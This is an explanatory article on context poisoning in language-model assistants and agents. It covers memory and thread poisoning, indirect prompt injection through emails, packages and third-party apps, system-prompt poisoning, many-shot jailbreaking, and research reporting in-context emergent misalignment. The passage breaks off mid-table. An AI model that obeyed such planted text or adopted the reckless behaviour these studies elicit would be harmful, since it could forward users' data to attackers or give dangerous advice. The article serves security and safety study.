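# Context poisoning in language models

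## The context window and the meanings of context poisoning

A large language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Context poisoning occurs when something false, misleading or hostile gets into the text the model reads, stays there, and distorts later answers or actions. An attacker may have planted it, or the model may have made a mistake and then read it back as fact. The term has circulated since at least the middle of 2025, but engineers, academic researchers and security bodies do not all use it to mean the same thing.

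### What a context window holds

The context window is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. Engineers also use the term for the maximum length of that text, measured in tokens.

In a typical chat product, the context window begins with the system prompt, where the developer sets out how the model should behave and which tools it may use. The conversation follows in order, with the user's messages alternating with the model's replies. Some applications also search a collection of documents and paste the best passages into the prompt, usually next to the question that prompted the search. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a file editor, also receives the result of each call, normally right after the call itself. Some products put memories from earlier sessions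 near the top with the system prompt, while others fetch them partway through. Developers vary this layout freely, but the model always receives one sequence of tokens.

Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chat and asks how much notice she must give. The lease requires sixty days; the model answers thirty. In a second message she asks for the latest date on which she can give notice if she wants to leave on 1 September, and in a third she asks for a letter to the landlord. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $u_1, u_2, u_3$ for her messages, $y_1, y_2, y_3$ for the replies, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The three replies then come from

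$$y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, u_1)$$
$$y_2 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, u_1, y_1, u_2)$$
$$y_3 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, u_1, y_1, u_2, y_2, u_3)$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same in every line. The model does not learn from the exchange or keep its own record of it, so the software has to supply the conversation again each time. The wrong answer $y_1$ is therefore part of the input to the second and third replies. If the model worked from its own figure, $y_2$ gives the deadline as 2 August instead of 3 July, and the letter now draws on two passages that agree with each other but contradict the lease. The lease is still in $u_1$, and the model may go back to it, but nothing in the set-up requires it to.

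Providers usually store intermediate results to avoid repeating the whole computation, and some keep the transcript on their servers. Neither practice changes what the next reply depends on. A company may train on old conversations, but that produces new weights for a later model.

### Threads, summaries and saved notes

A thread is a continuing conversation whose earlier messages the model rereads at every turn. *Thread*, an entry in MITRE ATLAS, notes that a thread can run over several sessions and that larger context windows let a bad instruction last longer in it. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. In a Slack channel with many participants, one person's message can affect how an agent later behaves towards the others.

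Long threads eventually approach the limit of the context window. The software then usually performs compaction, replacing the long history with a shorter summary so that the task can continue. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an outside developer's agent that played a video game for hundreds of hours. It summarised its recent actions every 100 turns and compressed those summaries every 1,000 turns. Simon Willison, in *How to Fix Your Context*, notes that such techniques matter more as a conversation nears the model's token limit. Compaction also affects whether an error persists. A summary of the tenant's thread might leave out the thirty-day figure, which would fix the problem. But it might instead keep "notice period: 30 days" and drop the lease, leaving nothing in the model's context that could show the figure is wrong.

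With persistent memory, an assistant saves notes in one session and reads them in later ones. MITRE's *Memory* describes the usual form as a database specific to each user, which the user controls through ordinary conversation, for example by asking the assistant to remember a preference. Willison mentions other versions, including the plan files that coding agents write and update during large jobs. A saved note affects the model only when the software copies it back into the context window, where the model reads it like any other text. Closing the chat removes the tenant's error from the context window, but if the assistant has saved a note that her notice period is thirty days, the error can return in a later session.

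### What role labels do, and what they leave open

Before chat software passes a conversation to the model, it wraps each piece in markers that assign a role: system, user, assistant or tool. Developers train their models to treat these roles differently, and in particular to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it.

The labels record the channel through which text arrived. They don't show whether the text is true, and often don't show who wrote it. The "assistant" label on the thirty-day answer is accurate but doesn't help the tenant. A "tool" label on a web page covers whatever the page's author put there, and the label on a retrieved document doesn't show who last edited it. The labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and a model's tendency to follow them comes from training. Nothing enforces them the way an operating system enforces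 limits on which files a program can open.

Developers can also give text more authority than its origin warrants. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers at Cisco found that approving the installation of a software package, a routine step, could let hostile text into the agent's persistent memory. At the time, Claude Code placed user memories in the system prompt, which the model had learned to rank highest, so text from a stranger's package carried that authority into later sessions and unrelated projects. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The account comes from Cisco's side and covers a single product, but the design choice is easy to make because a user's saved preferences seem like something a model should follow.

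### Three uses of the term

The oldest of the three current meanings involves no attacker. Google's paper *Gemini 2.5* uses "context poisoning", in quotation marks, to describe a problem with an agent playing a game. Misinformation about the state of the game got into the agent's list of goals and its summary. The agent then pursued impossible or irrelevant goals, and the false entries could take a very long time to undo. In June 2025, Drew Breunig's *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* gave the term the definition many engineers now use: a hallucination (a confident statement with no basis) or other error enters the context, and the model repeatedly refers to it.

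Breunig listed poisoning alongside three other failures, which he called distraction, confusion and clash. Distraction occurs when a context grows so long that the model relies too much on it and neglects what it learned in training. Confusion comes from superfluous material, such as descriptions of tools that the task does not need, and clash comes from material that contradicts other parts of the prompt. These categories overlap. His main evidence for clash is an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, who split the information in benchmark questions over several messages and saw scores drop by 39 per cent on average. According to Breunig, the models answered too early, and their wrong attempts stayed in the conversation and influenced the final answer, which also fits his definition of poisoning.

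A second meaning comes from work on long inputs. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, apply the term to the loss of accuracy that sets in as irrelevant or confusable text piles up around the evidence. Their definition is exact. Take a short prompt of length $N_0$, which the model answers correctly with probability $A(N_0)$. Add text that leaves the correct answer unchanged until the prompt has length $N$, and measure again. The "poisoning curve" is

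$$P(N) = A(N_0) - A(N)$$

and context poisoning occurs wherever $P(N)$ is positive and not negligible. (They set no threshold for "negligible".) This requires neither an attacker nor an error by the model, and a single long prompt is enough. They attribute the loss to competition for the model's attention, with a theorem on how far the evidence must stand out as its rivals multiply. Their experiments are small, in one case ten trials per condition on GPT-4o, a model well behind the current ones.

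Read literally, the definition covers any padding that lowers accuracy, even neutral text. Evidence suggests that neutral padding seldom does this, at least when the task is to find one fact. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested five open models of at most three billion parameters and found that neutral filler barely lowered accuracy for most of them. The losses came mainly from sentences that gave a different value for the item in question. Ghaffari and colleagues allow for this by counting distractors that compete with the evidence separately from prompt length. Still, the finding brings their meaning closer to the first one than their definition suggests, because the most harmful text is text that, taken at face value, supplies a wrong answer, which Breunig would classify as clash.

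Writers don't use consistent terms for this second meaning. Liu cites Ghaffari and colleagues but calls the decline "context rot". Willison uses "context rot" as the heading for all four of Breunig's failures, including poisoning. Readers who see "context rot" or "context poisoning" therefore have to check which decline the writer measured.

Security bodies use the term in a third sense, to mean deliberate manipulation. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, technique AML.T0080 in ATLAS, covers adversaries who manipulate the context used by an agent's language model to influence its answers or actions. According to the entry, this lets them "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". The technique has two sub-techniques, based on where the text is kept. Memory (AML.T0080.000) covers changes that carry over into future chat sessions, and Thread (AML.T0080.001) covers malicious instructions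 that take effect for the rest of one thread. MITRE identifies prompt injection, untrusted text that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction, as the means of attack for both. It added the three entries in October 2025, among fourteen techniques and sub-techniques that it drew up with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, followed in December 2025 with its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, developed with more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the list, summarises the entry as adversaries poisoning RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour, across sessions or agents. This is wider than MITRE's entry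 in two respects. It names the document collections that an agent searches, which neither MITRE sub-technique mentions, and it puts false knowledge first, whereas MITRE's sub-techniques focus on malicious instructions. For example, slipping a wrong bank account number into a company's supplier records, with no command attached, easily fits the OWASP entry. It also fits MITRE's general definition, but neither sub-technique was written with such an attack in mind.

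Both bodies treat duration as central. The ASI06 co-lead who wrote OWASP's account of the Claude Code case sees more danger in what an agent retains than in hostile text it encounters once. When OWASP announced the list, it also described memory poisoning that changed behaviour long after the first interaction.

### What the uses share, and how data poisoning differs

In all three uses, the problem is in the text, and the model's weights are unchanged. Given the same question without the bad text, the same model should answer as well as before. A rough test for a suspect answer is therefore to ask again in a new thread with memory switched off. This test has limits, since a model that misread the lease once may misread it again for the same reason. Deleting the original sentence also doesn't remove text that has spread into summaries, goals and files.

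The senses differ more in how long the poison persists. In the first and third senses, it persists because later steps read it again. In the second sense, it may do all its harm in a single answer to an overlong prompt. It becomes a lasting problem mainly in agents and long threads, where the clutter stays in the context from turn to turn.

Data poisoning works through training. The attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and training on them alters the model's weights. The fault is then present in every conversation, even when nothing in the context is corrupted. Deleting a note or opening a new thread does not remove it; someone has to retrain or replace the model. Ghaffari and colleagues make the distinction explicit by calling context poisoning a "non-training-data phenomenon". OWASP's older list of risks for language models, which Sotiropoulos reproduces, separates the two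 less clearly, because its entry on data poisoning covers the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. Pre-training and fine-tuning both set weights. Embeddings are numerical representations that search software uses to match documents to a question. When the corrupted "embedding data" are simply the documents in a search index, the poison reaches the language model through its context and leaves its weights unchanged.

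The two problems are also becoming more alike in practice. Sotiropoulos observes that companies increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of fine-tuning them, which moves the risks of fine-tuning from controlled training pipelines into systems already in use. An agent's memory may gain an entry every time somebody talks to it, whereas a training run has a start date and a data set that engineers can inspect.

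## How context poisoning differs from prompt injection

MITRE lists prompt injection as the way an attacker poisons a thread or a memory, so the two terms often appear together. Prompt injection is a way to get instructions into a model's context, while context poisoning is a corrupted state that continues to affect the model afterward. Many attacks involve both, but either can happen without the other.

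### Direct and indirect injection

In early prompt injections, people typed untrusted text directly into a chat to get around its content restrictions or to extract the developer's hidden instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described a second route, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in material that someone else's model is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a code library, and waits for an application to fetch it.

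Greshake and colleagues compared indirect prompt injection to running a stranger's program. Instructions and data reach the model in the same form, so when an application pastes untrusted text into the context window, the model may follow instructions in that text. They demonstrated this in test applications built on GPT-4 and in Microsoft's Bing Chat, where they hid instructions in parts of a web page that a browser doesn't display. They didn't report success rates, and the models they tested are now long out of date, but their terminology is still in use.

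The distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection isn't always clear. A user may copy a passage containing hostile text from a website and paste it into the chat, so the hostile text is in the user's own message even though someone else wrote it. Greshake and colleagues count this as a way to deliver an indirect injection.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat that sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

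### One email, two outcomes

Chang and colleagues separate injections that leave an agent's stored state unchanged from those that change it, using a pair of examples nearly the same as these. A company's assistant can read the finance inbox and send mail. A user asks it to summarize the morning's messages, and one of them, from an outsider, asks the reader to forward invoices to an outside address. In the first case, the agent forwards a single invoice. In the second, it saves the request as a user preference and forwards every invoice that comes in from then on.

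Write $s$ for the system prompt, $u_1$ for the request for a summary, $e$ for the hostile email and $m$ for the saved note. On the first day the agent's behaviour comes from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, u_1, e)$ in both versions. When the user opens a new session with a request $u_k$ about a new invoice, the two versions differ:

$$\text{one invoice forwarded:}\quad y_k \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, u_k)$$
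$$\text{preference saved:}\quad y_k \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, m, u_k)$$

The email $e$ appears in neither line, so deleting it after the first day has no effect. The note $m$ also appears to come from a more trusted source than the email did, because what entered as a stranger's message comes back as something the user supposedly wants. Chang and colleagues point out that this defeats a defence that limits what text from untrusted sources can make an agent do. Such a defence can cover the single forwarded invoice, but not a stored rule that later returns as trusted guidance. They don't consider this gap a flaw in the defence, because its designers built it for a different problem.

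The two attacks also require different amounts of work from the attacker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which describes injection attacks as a series of stages like those of conventional malware, notes that without persistence an attacker has to deliver the payload again for each interaction. In this example, the attacker would have to send another email for every invoice.

The single-invoice version, however, is limited to one invoice only if the thread ends or the agent stops acting on the email. While the thread continues, $e$ stays in the context window, and the agent may act on it again when another invoice comes up. In most of their demonstrations, Greshake and colleagues found that the model kept following the injected instruction for the rest of the session. An injection into a long thread therefore tends to poison that thread, even if the attacker wanted only one action.

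### Four questions

| Question | Prompt injection | Context poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Must the text give an order? | Yes | No; a false statement or a bad example will do |
| Must there be an attacker? | Nearly always | No |
| How long does the effect last? | One output is enough | As long as later steps read the text |
| When does it appear? | Usually at once | At once, or much later |

In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, an invoice contains a hidden instruction for the agent to report a lower total than the invoice shows. If the invoice instead had that wrong total printed on it, the agent would report the same figure without following any instruction. If it then wrote the figure into a ledger that it consulted the next month, the context would be poisoned without any injection.

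Attacks on memory often use an instruction once, to get a statement stored, and rely on the statement after that. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of bias planted through social media posts, treats the slanted material and the instruction to remember it as separate inputs that may reach the agent by different paths. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes an attack that directly hijacks only the tool call that writes to memory; the stored text then influences whatever the agent does in later sessions. An attacker who can write to the memory store doesn't need the instruction. *MEMORY Wins All* cites an earlier attack, MemMorph, that put plain declarative records into an agent's memory through a compromised database.

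The word "injection" implies an attacker, but the underlying failure can occur by accident, since a model may follow a sentence that its author meant for human readers. Greshake and colleagues mention early incidents in which retrieved text set off hostile replies, and one in which search chatbots cited each other's misinformation, all without adversarial prompting. Few people would call the second case an injection. It resembles what happened with Google's game-playing agent, which wrote a false belief into its own goals and then pursued them.

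The clearest difference between context poisoning and prompt injection is duration, although poisoned text can persist in more than one way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* distinguishes text that stays in a mailbox, calendar or document store until a search happens to fetch it from text in the application's long-term memory, which it says influences all future interactions. It describes reactivation as a matter of chance for the first kind and guaranteed for the second. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because some products load only relevant memories, and a model that reads a poisoned note may still ignore it. However, *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that planted memories could still take effect after several rounds of ordinary interaction.

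Timing is a poorer guide, because context poisoning can involve a delay but doesn't require one. *MemPoison* (2026) defines persistent memory poisoning as planting text in one turn that does harm in a later one. Chang and colleagues describe a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot that had three stages. Copilot read an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein that contained an injected instruction, completed the summary the user wanted and asked whether it had helped. Either a positive or a negative answer caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction, which affected later conversations.

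Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, studied third-party apps that share one conversation inside ChatGPT. Their malicious app wrote text into the conversation that led the model to misuse a second, innocent app. In one variant, the text had no effect until the user asked for a hotel, and the model then searched in the wrong city. In the other, the model called the hotel app immediately, without any request from the user. Both variants worked on all six ChatGPT models tested in May 2026, though one model needed different wording. The researchers wrote both apps themselves and report that the attacks succeeded, but not how often. The immediate variant shows that poisoned text can take effect immediately and still remain in the conversation.

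Wang and colleagues explain the word "poisoning" by analogy with the internet's domain name system, which translates site names into numerical addresses. A forged entry in a cache misdirects every lookup that uses the cache until somebody clears it, whereas a forged reply misdirects only one lookup. They still classify their attack as a kind of indirect prompt injection.

### When the operator's own instructions are corrupt

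*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes an attacker who alters the system prompt itself, so no document or email has to trick the model. The attacker may break into the application, exploit a flaw in a software library it uses, intercept its traffic with the model provider, or publish an app that already contains the corrupted prompt.

Their formal definition compares the original system prompt $s^t$ with a poisoned one, $s^p$. For a model $M$ with response function $f_M$, the attack exists if and only if

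$$\exists\, s^p, X \ \text{ such that } \ \forall x_i \in X,\quad f_M(s^p, x_i) \neq f_M(s^t, x_i)$$

where $X$ is a non-empty set of user prompts. This is very loose. It requires the answers to differ, without requiring them to get worse, and a single affected prompt is enough. An operator who improves the system prompt would satisfy it. Malice enters through Guo and Cai's description of the attacker, and the formula leaves it out.

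Their experiments are more informative, particularly those in which the poisoned text contains no instructions. In one, the system prompt contained worked examples with correct conclusions but bad reasoning, so a reviewer who checked only the conclusions would find no errors. To show that 9.8 is greater than 9.7, an example first compared the decimals as though they were whole numbers, ranking 8 above 7, and only then compared the 9s. The same method would wrongly rank 7.18 above 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8.

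Guo and Cai tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three DeepSeek models on tasks that included spam filtering, finding vulnerabilities in code and comparing decimals. They graded each attack as highly effective, partly effective or ineffective, and gave no success rates. Blunt instructions to bias the answers worked in every setting. The faulty reasoning worked best on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5. Large reasoning models sometimes noticed that the examples didn't make sense and hesitated, while the smallest DeepSeek model often failed to follow the bad method at all. Guo and Cai count GPT-4o as a reasoning model, which makes the comparison less clear. Asking the model to think step by step didn't help in the two tasks where they tried it; the user had to spell out the correct steps. All these models are old, so the results are little evidence of how often current ones would fail.

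System prompt poisoning differs from prompt injection more clearly in how the text gets in than in how long its effects last. A model that follows a corrupted system prompt is doing what its developers trained it to do with text in that position, and the failure is in the software that let somebody else write there. System prompt poisoning is thus context poisoning that needs no injection, although an injection can sometimes alter the system prompt too, as in the Claude Code case, where text from a software package ended up in the agent's system prompt. Guo and Cai distinguish their system prompt poisoning attack from prompt injection mainly by its duration, since a corrupted system prompt affects every later user while an injected user prompt affects that input or similar ones. But Greshake and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a GPT-4 application could save an injected instruction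 to memory and retrieve it after a reset.

### When the history is clean

*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the reverse situation. The attacker can read a user's earlier conversation with an agent, perhaps through a malicious plugin, but can't change it. The attacker then places one message in a tool result, web page or email, and the message cites something that really happened. If the user's bank transfer failed last week, for instance, the message can present a payment to the attacker as the step that completes it. An agent that checks the history will find the failed transfer, but no permission to pay anyone new.

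The team tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading material that contains hostile text. Another model wrote the earlier conversations, each five messages long, from customer-service and similar dialogues. ContextLure's overall success rate was 33.8 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent for the benchmark's standard attack. These figures match the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. On the three other models, ContextLure's success rate ranged from 11.2 to 41.1 per cent.

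The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 67.4 per cent on AgentDojo, but in the results table and the discussion of the results, that figure is the share of trials in which the agent completed the user's own task while under attack. The table's attack success rate of 33.8 per cent is the figure to rely on.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from citing real events. A rival attack that abuses the chat format reached 32.3 per cent in the same table, 1.5 points below ContextLure. The gap was also 1.5 points on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, where ContextLure reached 87.3 per cent and the rival 85.8. In a separate test with no defence in place, adding evidence from the conversation to persuasive messages raised their success rate from 38.0 to 44.6 per cent, but Han and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for that comparison. Under two of the five defences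 they tried, messages with evidence did slightly worse than those without it.

The effect counts as prompt injection, whatever its size. The attack depends on one new message that the agent obeys. The earlier conversation makes that message convincing, but everything in the conversation was true, so cleaning up the history wouldn't help. If the new message stays in the thread, it can then poison the context, like any other injected text.

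### Is poisoning just injection that lasts?

There is a good case for dropping the term "context poisoning". Nearly every deliberate attack in this literature starts with text that a model wrongly obeys, and a malicious preference that an agent saves and reads back later causes the same failure. On this view, which much of the literature shares, the saved note is an injection that reaches the model by a longer route. Chang and colleagues treat a lasting change to an agent's state as one of nine dimensions along which prompt injections vary, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats persistence as a stage in an attack that begins with injection. Even OWASP, in its account of the Claude Code case, calls the result "persistent prompt injection". The two problems may also share a cause, since models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data. If developers fixed that, neither the invoice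 thief's original email nor the saved rule would work.

The term "persistent prompt injection" largely fits stored commands, such as an outsider's request to forward invoices, but it doesn't fit poisoned text that contains no command. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would ignore the outsider's request, but it would still copy a wrong bank account number from a supplier record, because it is supposed to use data. If the record counted as an implicit instruction to believe it, so would every other sentence in the context window, including the true ones, and the term "injection" would no longer identify anything in particular.

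Cases without an attacker are even harder to classify as prompt injection. The tenant's assistant misread her lease and then relied on its own wrong answer. Nobody injected the thirty-day figure, and a filter for hostile instructions would not have caught it, but it affected the conversation in the same way a planted falsehood would have.

The label also has practical effects. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and cites another team that reached the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues found that most of the nine injection benchmarks they examined focus on attacks that do not change the agent's stored state, so a good score on one of them may be no evidence that saved rules are safe. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that any app connected to ChatGPT could write to a shared store, which kept no record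 of which app had written what. OpenAI ruled the findings out of scope for its bug bounty, which at the time treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a flaw in the platform.

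## How earlier text changes what a model does next

Poisoned text influences a model through the same process that lets the model follow a conversation or pick up a format from a few examples, so developers can't disable that process without also disabling those abilities.

### One token at a time

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. For a context $c$ and a reply made up of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the probability of the whole reply is

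$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

During training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. Most of that text is consistent with itself. A contract that sets a sixty-day notice period in one clause rarely gives thirty days in another, and a rude narrator usually stays rude. To predict such text well, the model has to use earlier passages, whether or not they are true.

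Random selection makes this worse when the model gives more than one word a substantial probability. Suppose the model in the tenant's chat gave "sixty" a probability of 60 per cent and "thirty" 40 per cent (the numbers are invented), and the software happened to draw "thirty". The transcript now contains "thirty" but not its probability, so at the next turn the text looks the same as if the model had given "thirty" a probability of 99 per cent.

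### Attention and induction heads

Models use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each position $i$ the model computes a query vector $q_i$, and at every position $j$ up to that point it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

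Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The model then passes on the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Each layer runs many copies of this mechanism in parallel, called attention heads, and each head has learned its own way of matching.

The attention weights at each position add up to one, so giving more weight to one earlier passage leaves less for the others. Suppose the relevant token has a match score of 3 and five neutral tokens each score 0. The relevant token gets $e^3/(e^3+5)$, or 80 per cent of the weight. Adding five more neutral tokens reduces that to 67 per cent, but instead adding a single token that also scores 3 reduces it to 44 per cent. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* likewise found that conflicting values did more harm than filler. The formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

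Some attention heads work in pairs to continue patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes circuits that, in a sequence of the form $[A][B]\dots[A]$, raise the probability that $[B]$ comes next. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a head in an earlier layer first links each token to the one before it. When $[A]$ comes up again, the induction head in a later layer then uses those links to find the token that followed $[A]$ last time and makes that token more likely. If "The cat sat on the mat" appears early in a text, a later "The cat" makes "sat on the mat" more likely. The circuit matches against the context instead of the training data, so it can also continue a sequence that did not appear in the training data, including a false one.

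Experiments on small models suggest that they rely on these heads to predict from context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models on artificial token sequences that they had to learn to predict from the context. Setting the output of the induction heads to zero reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. The model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference.

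Copying can explain why a phrase such as "notice period: thirty days" tends to recur once it is in a thread, but not how a few pieces of reckless financial advice could change a model's answer to a question about loneliness. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that the induction heads that copy text also support looser kinds of pattern-matching in large models, but this is harder to demonstrate than literal copying.

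### Inferring the task or character from the text

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as the ability to learn and apply new associations from the context, without any change to the weights. For example, if a prompt contains sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped, a model starts to use the labels with their new meanings after enough examples.

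One influential account treats this as Bayesian inference. In training, the model has met many kinds of text, such as legal advice, spam, jokes and arguments between strangers. The context is evidence about which kind it is now continuing. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, write this for a set of tasks $T_1,\dots,T_M$, each with a prior probability $\rho(T_m)$ before the model reads anything. After a document $D$,

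$$p(T_m \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid T_m)\,\rho(T_m)}{\sum_{k} p(D \mid T_k)\,\rho(T_k)}$$

and the model predicts the next symbol by averaging over the tasks, each weighted by this probability. A "task" here can just as well be a character or a tone of voice.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that a model can continue a chat either as a careful adviser or as a reckless one, and that the odds on the reckless adviser start at 1 to 999. The context then supplies examples of advice, each 1.2 times as likely to come from the reckless adviser as from the careful one. Every example multiplies the odds by 1.2, so after $n$ of them the odds are $1.2^n/999$. They become even at

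$$n = \frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.2} \approx 37.9$$

or about 38 examples.

| Examples in the context | Probability of the reckless adviser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 19.2% |
| 38 | 50.5% |
| 50 | 90.1% |
| 60 | 98.3% |

Each example adds the same amount of evidence, but the first 20 raise the probability by less than 4 percentage points, and the next 30 raise it by 86. A tester who stopped at 20 might conclude that the examples were harmless.

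By the same arithmetic, more examples can overcome safety training that only makes bad behaviour less likely at the start. If developers cut the opening odds tenfold, to 1 in 9,990, the break-even point moves from 38 examples to 51. When Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions, they found that alignment training had made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples. In their experiments on small models trained on artificial text, heavier fine-tuning also changed what the models knew about each task, so the limitation may depend on how much training developers do.

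### The many-shot curve and the point where behaviour flips

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere measured how the effect grows with the number of examples. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, put demonstrations of undesirable behaviour in the context and found that their effect followed a power law up to hundreds of examples. If $p(n)$ is the probability that the model gives to a response of the demonstrated kind after $n$ examples, the relation has the form

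$$-\log p(n) = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

where $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$ are constants fitted to each case. With $K=0$ and $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, four times as many examples would halve the left-hand side.

The models in that work, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are out of date, but the comparison with harmless tasks is still useful. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* includes similar curves for six ordinary benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, and Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. A model that gets better at trivia as it reads more trivia examples shows the same kind of response.

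A power law doesn't say when a model will start to behave differently. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a model that does. They write the log-odds in favour of a behaviour after $N$ examples as

$$\log o(N) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting log-odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ allows for later examples counting for less than earlier ones. Behaviour flips when the log-odds reach zero, at

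$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The toy example is the case with $\alpha=0$. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 would raise its break-even point from 38 examples to about 94.

Their main tests gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples. Each example asked whether the model would say a certain statement, then gave the "yes" or "no" that fit one of five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Half the matching answers were "yes" and half "no", so the model couldn't succeed by repeating one word. With more examples, the share of the model's answers that matched the persona rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as in the table above.

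Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering, adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a persona. In the formula this changes $b$, so pushing towards the persona should make the flip happen earlier, and it did. The predicted and observed flip points had a correlation of 0.97. The team tested each prediction on steering strengths left out of the fit, but with the same personas and model, so the result doesn't show that the formula would work on an unfamiliar model or a messy real conversation. The formula also fitted average behaviour better than individual answers, and the main experiments covered only choices between two options.

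A Bayesian formula's good fit is also weak evidence that models perform Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on small models trained on artificial text. When they fitted the whole curve, all four had nearly the same error, between 0.027 and 0.028. Their Bayesian formula did best when they fitted only the first 5 per cent of the points and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. Other researchers think that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, the method used in training, or that models use different methods for different tasks. Several of these accounts lead to the same practical prediction for context poisoning, that a model can look unaffected by a pattern in its context and then change quickly when slightly more of the pattern is added.

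### A few bad examples and unrelated questions

Emergent misalignment is the spread of a narrow kind of bad behaviour to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning, when a model trained on one kind of undesirable behaviour began to give harmful answers elsewhere. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in the context could have the same effect. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first strengthened the effect.

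Their prompts showed harmful replies in a repeated question-and-answer pattern and ended with a gap for the next reply, so a model might be affected by reading harmful text or by being placed halfway through a series of harmful replies. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated these two possibilities. They presented the same eight answers, which gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions on a wide range of subjects, and repeated this with ten different sets of eight answers in each domain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply. A reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

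Models gave misaligned answers 30.6 per cent of the time when the financial advice appeared as their own earlier replies, and 0.6 per cent of the time when the same advice appeared as documents. For extreme sports, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 per cent. The gap hardly changed when Liu and colleagues dropped every question that touched on money, physical danger, health, crime or people in crisis. When asked about isolation after a move abroad, one model that had seen the advice as its own replies recommended cutting off friends and family. When it saw the same text as excerpts, it suggested learning some of the language and getting involved in the community. People who labelled a sample of the answers without knowing which condition they came from found much the same rates of misalignment as the judge.

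The team then varied the presentation of one set of financial advice, with 128 answers for each version.

| How the model saw the advice | Misaligned answers |
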